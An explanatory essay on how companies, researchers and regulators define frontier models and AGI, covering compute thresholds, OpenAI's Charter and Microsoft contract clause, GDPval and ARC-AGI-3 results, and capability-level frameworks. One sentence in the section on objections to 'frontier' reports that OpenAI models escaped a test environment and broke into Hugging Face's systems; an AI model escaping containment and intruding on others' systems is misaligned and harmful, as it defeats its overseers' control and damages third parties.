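# How AI developers and regulators define frontier models and AGI

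## What the terms mean and which documents define them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Because frontier models are defined relative to other models, some model is always at the frontier, even if its abilities are modest. People disagree about whether AGI exists yet. Neither term has a single agreed definition, and companies and governments have each written their own.

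On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. The rules of the European Union and California depended on how much computation had gone into the model, what large-scale harm it might cause and, in California, how much revenue its developer earned. The main laws on frontier AI did not depend on whether Brockman was right.

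### Models, training and benchmarks

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, and a procedure for combining them with the user's input. Training is the search for good parameter values. A computer runs the model on a piece of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the word that follows, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers and on tasks whose solutions can be checked, such as writing code that can be tested by running it.

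Older AI systems did one job, such as reading postcodes or recommending films. A general-purpose model learns from broad data, and its users can apply it to translation, programming or legal drafting without building a new system for each. Many writers call the same thing a "foundation model". *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024) treats the difference as mostly one of emphasis, with "general-purpose" stressing the range of things a model can do and "foundation" stressing its place in the supply chain, as the base on which other firms build products. Frontier models are the most capable models in this class. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) listed GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B as models at or near the frontier in August 2024. "Frontier"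 is a relative term, and all four have since fallen far behind the leading models.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic steps that training takes. One step, a single addition or multiplication, is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. (The similar-looking FLOPS, operations per second, is a measure of a chip's speed, and people often confuse the two.) For language models engineers use a rough formula:

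C ≈ 6 × N × D

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training data. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out the corrections to the parameters takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters at a time, N counts only the ones in use. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold of 10^25 in European law and below California's threshold of 10^26.

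According to Fried, OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips to train Astra. If each of 100,000 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second (a round figure for illustration), together they would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. Lawmakers count operations because more data and compute have led to predictable improvements in performance, a pattern that Schuett describes and researchers call scaling laws. Compute can therefore stand in for capability, and a developer can estimate compute before training begins.

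Testing a model is the more direct way to find out what it can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The score depends on the set-up as well as on the model. In the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, for example, a system must explore an unfamiliar environment and infer its goal without instructions. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), the benchmark's organisers, ARC Prize, scored the same model, Astra, at 62.7% with their standard software and at 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. A rule that relies on a benchmark score therefore has to specify the software too.

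### Where the words come from

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The term did not catch on at the time. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who did more than anyone to spread it, came across Gubrud's article only years later.

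According to Goertzel's *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, the term was coined a second time around 2002, when Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people. Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The inventor Ray Kurzweil's term, "strong AI", was unsuitable because its opposite, "weak AI", was an insult to existing systems and their makers, and because philosophers already used "strong AI" for John Searle's idea that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

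Goertzel was never quite happy with the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). He concedes that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is; Legg helped collect more than 70 definitions of it. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist, also criticized the term, in remarks quoted by a reader in the comments on *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a 2023 guide for people who speak to governments about AI risk. Sutskever said that "AGI" stresses generality above all else, and that the early language model GPT-3 already qualified by that standard. Yet OpenAI was not comfortable calling GPT-3 AGI, because people want the term to mean human-level competence. The term mentions only breadth, which is a separate scale from skill.

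The content of AGI definitions has also changed. Pennachin and Goertzel once described AGI as software that solves complex problems in many domains and controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". The website Globaia sets this passage beside OpenAI's much drier definition. The definitions companies now use no longer mention worries and feelings. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser (2026) makes the general point that the meaning of the term has slipped since it was confined to technical papers.

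For *Frontier AI*, Nerlich (2023) searched news and academic databases and found the first clear uses of "frontier AI" around 2018, quite a few of them in Chinese sources. In March of that year, China's science minister, Wan Gang, spoke of training scientists for "key and frontier AI-related science issues". "Frontier" then meant "cutting-edge" and did not imply danger.

Definitions of frontier models began to include danger during the policy debate of 2023. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published on 6 July by Markus Anderljung and many co-authors, some of them at OpenAI, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models whose dangerous capabilities could pose severe risks to public safety. On 26 July OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, which defined frontier models by comparison with the most advanced existing models. By September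 the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. Nerlich shows that the government's announcement repeated wording from a July blog post by Anderljung and two colleagues. The summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November made "frontier AI" a subject of international diplomacy.

The term "frontier model" by now covered two ideas, danger and rank among other models. A model classed as frontier because it is dangerous stays in the class after better models overtake it, while one classed by rank drops out. At the Seoul summit of 2024, 16 companies signed commitments that define the frontier by rank. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, November 2026) still found no agreed definition, and grouped those in use into definitions based on relative capability, risk and training compute.

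### The objection to "frontier"

Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, called for people to reject the term "frontier AI" altogether. As Ravindran and colleagues summarize the argument, the term is hype that refers to something hypothetical and draws attention away from the harms AI already causes and towards "existential risk", the danger of human extinction or something close to it.

The metaphor also flatters a handful of companies by casting them as pioneers in empty territory. In *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Jacobin, 2024), Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier recall the racism, imperialism, violence and exploitation involved in the American drive to conquer the frontier. According to a notice of the essay from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, they argue that large technology companies use the image to excuse a lack of oversight. Before the Bletchley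 summit, the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda. He also said that OpenAI coined the term. Nerlich's findings from 2018 are evidence against that, although people at OpenAI did help write the 2023 definition that governments took up.

People who use the term defend it mainly as a convenience. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* calls it "very helpful" for picking out the most advanced models at a given moment, which are the focus of much AI governance work. The guide also concedes much to the critics. One person consulted associated the word with colonial expansion, and because industry has settled on the term, those who adopt it may look friendlier to industry than they are. However, the word is well received in Washington, where it recalls John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier". Schuett notes Helfrich's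 criticism but keeps the term.

That defence works for statutes, where the metaphor does little harm because a legal line at 10^26 FLOP would catch the same models whatever they were called. The metaphor matters more when lawmakers choose what to regulate. Here the critics have a case that does not depend on the word, since biased systems in policing and hiring harm people whether or not anyone builds something more dangerous. But the claim that frontier risks are merely hypothetical has become harder to defend since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Frontier AI, Power, and the Public Interest*, Leslie, Ashurst and colleagues make a different objection, that grand talk of a historic turning point produced only voluntary commitments and light-touch institutes.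 That was a fair description of the first summits, but it fits less well now that the European Union and California have binding rules.

### What a definition is for

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of key terms, argues that definitions can shape both policy agendas and how well a law can be enforced. In company and government documents, a definition may state an aim, trigger a duty, or allocate money and rights, and how precise it needs to be depends on which of these it does.

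OpenAI's charter, a public statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and makes it the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. This definition can be vague because it is part of an aim, which can attract staff or set a direction without anyone having to measure "most economically valuable work."

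Developers and governments both attach duties to definitions, so the definitions must be testable. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "critical" threshold for hacking. A model meets it if it could find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI placed in this category. As a result, the company slowed the release to add safety testing and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, required firms to share technical information with the federal government about future models above certain compute thresholds, according to Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence*.

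When money depends on the definition of AGI, the parties want one they can apply without a long debate. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could apply that test, but it doesn't measure how the system reasons. Tech Policy Press draws the cynical conclusion that definitions of AGI mostly suit the economic arrangements of whoever offers them. This is hardly a criticism of contracts, whose terms are meant to suit the parties, but it is a more serious charge against a company that presents its definition to the public as a scientific one. A term can also help raise money without being defined in a contract. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal, as Bender (2026) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence*.

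The table gives the usual job of a definition in each type of document, and who can hold the writer to it.

| Document | Who writes it | Who can enforce it | Main job of its definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | The company | Mainly the company's own board | State an aim |
| Commercial contract | The companies that sign it | Either party, through a court or arbitrator | Allocate money and rights |
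| Safety framework | The developer | The developer; in California, also the attorney general | Trigger a duty |
| Securities filing | A company that sells shares to the public | The securities regulator, and investors who sue over misleading statements | State an aim, with legal liability for misleading investors |
| Statute | A legislature | Regulators, prosecutors and courts | Trigger a duty |
| Executive order | A president | Federal agencies, within powers that statutes already give them | Trigger a duty |

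A safety framework starts as a company's voluntary commitment, but California requires the largest developers to publish one and can fine them for breaking it, so a threshold that a company chose can become legally enforceable. An executive order can impose duties quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as quickly, as happened to Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. The June 2026 order has a new definition of "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking ability.

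Similar terms in different documents also cover different models. Barrett and colleagues treat "frontier model" as roughly equivalent to the "dual-use foundation model" of Order 14110 and to the European category of general-purpose models with systemic risk. But the order's main compute threshold was 10^26 FLOP, ten times the 10^25 above which European law presumes systemic risk. The model in the worked example above, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would have fallen below the American threshold and above the European one.

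## AGI as outperforming people at paid work

OpenAI's Charter, published in April 2018, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter's wording has not changed since at least March 2019, according to Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. The definition compares machines with people at their jobs, without offering a theory of intelligence or mentioning consciousness. Each of its four conditions is open to interpretation.

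### The four conditions

**"Highly autonomous."** A highly autonomous system would take on a piece of work, choose the steps, notice its own mistakes and finish with little supervision. A program that drafts a contract when a lawyer asks for one and then waits for corrections is a tool, however good the draft. The Charter doesn't specify how little supervision a system must need, or distinguish what it could do alone from what its makers allow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for its September 2026 model, describes a model that fills routine gaps with sensible assumptions but waits for the user's answer on consequential decisions. This is good design, and it makes the product less autonomous than the model might be.

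To "outperform humans", a system must do better than people, not just match them. The phrase doesn't specify whether those people are beginners, typical practitioners or the best in the field, whose abilities differ widely in most professions. It also doesn't specify how to measure performance. For example, a system that translates slightly worse than a professional, at a thousandth of the price, could take most of the market without being better than professionals at translation.

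**"Most"** can be measured by wages or by number of workers. Suppose that a system does all desk work better than people but no manual work, and that desk workers make up 45% of the workforce but earn 60% of the wages (invented figures). The system then does most economically valuable work if measured by wages, but less than half if measured by workers. The mix of paid work also changes. Once a machine does a job cheaply, people earn less from that job and shift to work the machine does badly. A system could therefore outperform people at most of the jobs of 2018 but not at most of the jobs that remain.

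**"Economically valuable work"** literally includes nursing, plumbing and driving, so a model without a body would have to compensate by outperforming people at a great deal of desk work. The phrase also excludes unpaid work, an objection that Rebecca Johnson, an expert in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, raised in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation, institutions and what a society chooses to reward, and that the phrase gives productivity priority over care, responsibility and ethical judgement. She asked why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence at all.

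OpenAI defined AGI for its mission, and for that purpose marking the point at which the world changes matters more than describing a mind. A system that met the Charter's conditions could displace most wage earners and move their income to whoever owned the system. Those effects would follow whether or not the system understood anything, and they are the ones that governments and voters have most reason to care about. The definition also rests on something observable, since employers and customers judge work every day and pay accordingly. Even a hostile writer at techtrenches.dev grants that the definition could be checked "because it pointed at payroll". Applying it doesn't require first choosing among the seventy-odd definitions of intelligence that Legg helped collect.

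Employment figures are slow to reflect what AI systems can do, because firms take years to reorganise and licensing laws keep people in some jobs regardless of what machines can do. A system could meet the Charter's definition of AGI well before those figures changed, and by the time they did, it would be late to influence the outcome. Someone therefore has to test the performance of AI systems directly.

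OpenAI has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) gives this as the company's definition and does not mention the Charter's. A system that did most paid work superbly but failed at puzzles any child can solve would meet the Charter's definition, but many people would hesitate to call it generally smarter than a human. A system that reasoned brilliantly but couldn't be trusted with a week's work might be called smarter than humans and still not meet the Charter's definition. Johnson objects that "smarter" sounds intuitive until someone tries to measure it and has to decide which humans to compare the system with, on which tasks, and with which tools. The Charter's definition leaves some of these choices open too, but specifying "work" narrows them.

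### The clause in the Microsoft contract

In July 2019 OpenAI used the term AGI in a business deal with Microsoft. OpenAI needed capital for computing power, but said in the announcement, which Willison quotes, that building a product would mean changing its focus. It planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

Microsoft's commercial rights covered only "pre-AGI" technology and would lapse if OpenAI achieved AGI. Declaring AGI would have left OpenAI in sole control of its most valuable technology, which Microsoft had helped fund. But Microsoft would then have had little reason to keep supplying OpenAI with money and computers. With only the Charter's definition of AGI public, OpenAI had a motive to interpret it loosely and Microsoft had a motive to interpret it strictly.

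The 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by a profit figure. In December 2024 The Information reported, from documents that OpenAI had distributed to investors, that AGI would arrive only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled. Those investors included Microsoft, and the total was about $100 billion. This definition protected Microsoft, which could lose the technology only once it was capable of paying the early investors in full. OpenAI gave up the chance of an early exit, because a system that outperformed most workers but earned thin margins would not have counted as AGI. The two companies could still have disagreed about whether a system met the condition, because its ability to generate profits would have been a forecast.

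In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Until the panel did so, Microsoft kept exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and developers could reach OpenAI's models by API (the connection that lets other software call a model) only through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI was also paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and those payments would have stopped at AGI, according to techtrenches.dev.

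Under these terms, if the panel had verified a declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity, its income from OpenAI's sales and perhaps several years of access to the research. OpenAI would have kept that income and been free to sell through rival clouds. If the panel had rejected the declaration, OpenAI would have gained nothing.

On 27 February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. Declaring AGI would therefore have had the same consequences as in October, and both companies still treated AGI as an event that could occur under their contract.

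Two months later the companies removed the AGI trigger from their agreement. Under the terms of 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its own revenue. It keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI thus gained much of what AGI would have brought it without having to prove AGI, and a declaration of AGI could no longer interrupt Microsoft's income. Willison and the technology site The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, Willison because of the phrase about technology progress. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed this in September, telling reporters that there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

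From then on, declaring AGI cost neither company anything under the contract. The writer at techtrenches.dev counts 129 days between the new terms and Brockman's welcome to the "AGI era", but concedes that the timing doesn't establish a motive. Under the old terms, Brockman's claim would have been easier to doubt because it would have been worth money to OpenAI. Microsoft would also have had a strong reason to contest it, and a panel would have had to rule. The April terms removed an incentive to exaggerate, but they also removed the only outside body whose ruling either company had agreed to accept.

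### GDPval, a test of paid tasks

In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a test that comes close to the Charter's wording. It consists of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. According to a summary at labindex.pages.dev, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks. Each task requires a finished piece of work, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a presentation. Graders compare the model's version with a human expert's without knowing which is which, and either prefer one or call a tie.

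One of the tasks is work that audio technicians are paid to do for touring bands, and it bears little resemblance to an exam question. The technician has to produce a one-page stage plan for the band's managers to send to each venue, with icons for every microphone and amplifier and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The brief describes five musicians: two lead singers who have in-ear monitors but also like to hear their voices from the floor speakers, a drummer who sings, a guitarist who doesn't sing, and a bass player who also plays the accordion.

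The usual GDPval score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 13.7%, and GPT-5 scored nearly three times that (BusinessGhana, *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led the original results, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 (TechRadar, *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*). GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and GPT-5.5 set a record of 84.9% on 23 April 2026 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists comparable scores of 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

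The score rose from 13.7% to 84.9% across models released less than two years apart, an increase too large to be explained by flaws in the method. But the score counts ties with the expert as well as wins, so a model that tied on every task would score 100% without outperforming anyone. Testing the Charter's condition requires counting only the wins. Graders also agree with one another only about 66–71% of the time, according to labindex.pages.dev, so a two-point gap between models means little.

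OpenAI then changed the version of the test that it reported. The launch tables in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from July, contain no win-or-tie score. They give results from GDPval-AA, a version run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, which uses 220 of the tasks and a panel of judges. As Artificial Analysis explains in its methodology, the judges compare models with each other, and the comparisons produce Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that judges prefer model A to model B is

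P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. In late November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led the table in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866, against a reference model fixed at 1600. The gap of 266 points implies that judges would prefer Opus 5.5 about 82% of the time. It implies nothing about an audio technician or a lawyer, because no professional's work is in the comparison.

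The launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives no results for either version of GDPval, so it doesn't show how often Astra's work beats a professional's. The writer at techtrenches.dev reports that GDPval is also missing from the system card (the accompanying safety and testing document). The tasks may contribute indirectly to one figure on the launch page. Artificial Analysis gave GDPval-AA a fifth of the weight in version 4.1 of its Intelligence Index, a composite score, and OpenAI's table lists Astra at 61.2 on version 4.1.1, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7.

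The writer at techtrenches.dev rightly calls this "the omission worth asking about", but there is less reason for suspicion than it seems. OpenAI had already stopped giving the win-or-tie score in its July launch, before anyone spoke of an AGI era, and a model had already scored 85%, which left little room to measure further improvement. The Astra page reports harder tests of office work. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long professional workflows from 55 fields, Astra scored 59.3%, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, another test of professional work, it scored 41.4%, against 18.1% for Sol. According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), the successor released in November, GPT-6.2 Astra, gained another 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. These tests are closer to real work than GDPval, but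 OpenAI's tables give no human scores for them, so the results don't show whether the models outperform humans.

Even a perfect GDPval score would not show that a system meets the Charter's definition of AGI, because each GDPval task covers a single piece of work and a job involves more than that. In the stage-plan task, the brief already contains everything the technician would normally have to find out, such as who sings, who doesn't use the in-ear monitors and which instruments need their own connection. On a real job, the technician also has to notice when the brief is wrong and deal with a venue that has too few speakers.

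Errors also accumulate over a longer job. If a project has ten linked steps and a system gets each one right 95% of the time, it will complete the project without errors only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), unless it catches and fixes its own mistakes. Some newer tests try to capture this, including Artificial Analysis's AA-Briefcase, which is built around projects that last several weeks, with many linked tasks and thousands of source files. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, concluded from the first GDPval results that people could use the models "to offload some of their work". That could change the labour market a good deal without any system doing a whole job, but such systems would not meet the Charter's definition, which requires high autonomy.

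### "Welcome to the AGI era"

At the Astra briefing on 3 September 2026, Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing", but that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He said people might decide in a couple of years that AGI had arrived with about this model. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a New Stack report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). He left it to others to judge whether Astra qualified, but said he personally thought "we're there".

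His argument for Astra, described in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), rested largely on computer use. Until recently, a company that wanted an AI system to work with its software needed programmers to write a connector for each application. But almost every program already has an interface built for a very general intelligence, its human user. A model that can read the screen, move the mouse and type needs no connectors, and in principle it can do whatever a person does at a desk. In OpenAI's earliest days, its researchers discussed training such an agent.

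Astra's skill with a computer is the part of the launch closest to the Charter's definition of AGI, since so much paid work now happens on a computer. The measurements are good but not decisive. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's table also gives 70.2% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released in July. If skill with a computer is what makes Astra AGI, a rival model had come within three points of it that summer without anyone announcing an AGI era.

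The best-known supporter of the claim was Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who wrote that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia is a major partner of OpenAI and sells the hardware such models run on, so his endorsement carries less weight than a disinterested one. More direct evidence came from the ARC Prize Foundation, whose representative Greg Kamradt is quoted on OpenAI's launch page. He said that Astra had beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of the levels in the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. But the foundation also wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI".

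Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt to new problems, and that there will probably never be a single test for something general. Walsh was also confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Such examples would be a fair challenge to the claim that Astra is generally smarter than humans, but they would bear on the Charter's definition only if they were work that someone would pay for.

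Johnson went further and denied that anyone could make the judgement, because AGI has no definition stable enough to measure against. She called it "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". Her argument goes a little too far, because a definition that is vague at its edges, like the Charter's, can still exclude clear cases and help people decide what evidence to ask for. OpenAI's launch tables did not compare Astra with people across most paid work, and Astra does not do manual jobs such as plumbing. The claim is therefore unproven under the Charter's definition, and it may well be false if that definition is read literally, counting workers and including manual jobs.

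Siegler, a technology columnist, thought AGI had become a marketing term and that Brockman was simply using it as one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called it a marketing term too. Siegler found the announcement flippant, and thought it mattered more that earlier models had played a significant part in supervising Astra's training. If that continues and speeds up, it could change the pace of AI development, whether or not the result is called AGI.

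Bauschard (2026), who writes about education, reads Brockman's statement most charitably in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, as a historical claim rather than a measurement. Similarly, the first smartphone began the smartphone era even though it lacked most of what phones do today. Bauschard accepts that Astra is a major advance in computer use and rapid learning, but finds no public evidence that it is superior at most economically valuable work, and settles on the term "proto-AGI".

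This fits what Brockman said, including his hedges. It also means the claim can't be checked for some years, because an era can be recognized only in retrospect. The claim could be checked sooner against the Charter's definition. OpenAI compared GPT-5.5 with working professionals in 44 occupations, and it could publish the same comparison for Astra, preferably with wins and ties counted separately and with projects that last longer than a single brief.

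## AGI as a measured range of mental abilities

In April 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat experienced professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, the test of paid tasks. In May it scored 0.43% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, although people who had never seen the games could work out how to win them. Anyone who defines AGI by paid work will care more about the GDPval result, but other researchers care more about the puzzles because they define AGI by a system's range of mental abilities, whatever its economic effect.

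Their main reason is that economic value doesn't always reflect intelligence. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI* that a narrow technology such as the iPhone can generate billions without being generally intelligent. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) note in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* that emotional intelligence may have no clear market value.

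### Google DeepMind's levels

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, compared nine definitions of AGI and drew up six principles for a better one. The definition should describe what a system can do, not how it does it or whether it is conscious. It should require both breadth and skill. It should also require the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help, but not the ability to do physical tasks. Showing an ability in a test should be enough, without deploying the system. The tests should resemble tasks people value, and the definition should mark stages of progress instead of a single endpoint.

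The result is a grid, with skill on one side and scope, either narrow or general, on the other.

| Level | Skill required | A narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
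| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

"Skilled adults" are people who already have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may perform much better on a few. Morris and colleagues place the definition in OpenAI's Charter at about Level 4 and most of the others at Level 2. Some disputes about whether AGI has arrived are therefore about which level should count as AGI.

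Autonomy has a separate scale. At the lowest level, people do everything themselves. Above that, the AI serves as a tool, as a consultant that acts when asked, as an equal collaborator, as an expert that leads while a person gives feedback, and finally as an agent that works alone. Better systems make the higher levels practical, but people still choose how much autonomy to allow, so a very capable system can remain a tool.

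GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, probably belongs at Level 2, as a Competent AGI. The evidence comes mostly from its predecessors. GPT-5.5's results against professionals on GDPval suggest at least median skill at office tasks, and GPT-6 Astra completed most levels of the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than the median person who finished them. Level 3 is possible, since GPT-5.5's win-or-tie rate of 85% is close to the 90th percentile if ties count in full. But GDPval covers single pieces of office work, and a general rating has to cover most cognitive tasks. On the autonomy scale, GPT-6 Astra fits the "expert" level because it fills routine gaps itself and waits for the user on consequential decisions. Morris and colleagues expected that kind of use mainly from Level 3 systems, but said an uneven system might be given more autonomy in the tasks it does best.

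This placement is a judgement, because the framework came without a test. Morris and colleagues did not specify which tasks count or what share of them a system must pass, though they guessed that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that the grid has five grades of skill above zero but treats generality as yes-or-no, and they propose grades of generality too. The objection is a good one, because systems like Astra differ from people more in where their gaps fall than in their typical skill, and a label such as "Competent AGI" hides those gaps.

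### A score out of 100

Hendrycks and colleagues tried to supply the missing tests. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists built this theory from a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each group suggests an underlying ability. The theory arranges abilities in three layers, with more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad ones such as visual processing in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The general factor reflects the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on others.

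Hendrycks and colleagues use ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
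| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a draft read yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
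| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's most striking result is its zero for long-term memory storage. It could discuss a novel at length but did not reliably retain anything from the conversation the next day. Developers work around this by feeding the model very long inputs or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

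Averages can hide a weakness like this. Suppose that system A earns full marks on nine abilities and nothing for memory storage, while system B earns 90% on all ten:

A: (9 × 10) + 0 = 90

B: 10 × 9 = 90

Suppose system A scores 100% on nine of ten abilities and zero on retaining what it learns, while system B scores 90% on all ten. Both average 90%, but A would have to relearn its job each day. A geometric mean (multiply the ten fractions, then take the tenth root) gives A zero and B 90%. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system reaches a level only if it passes a threshold in every family of abilities.

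Changing the weights also changes the total a lot. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40%, GPT-5 would score 74. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20% each instead, it would score 44.

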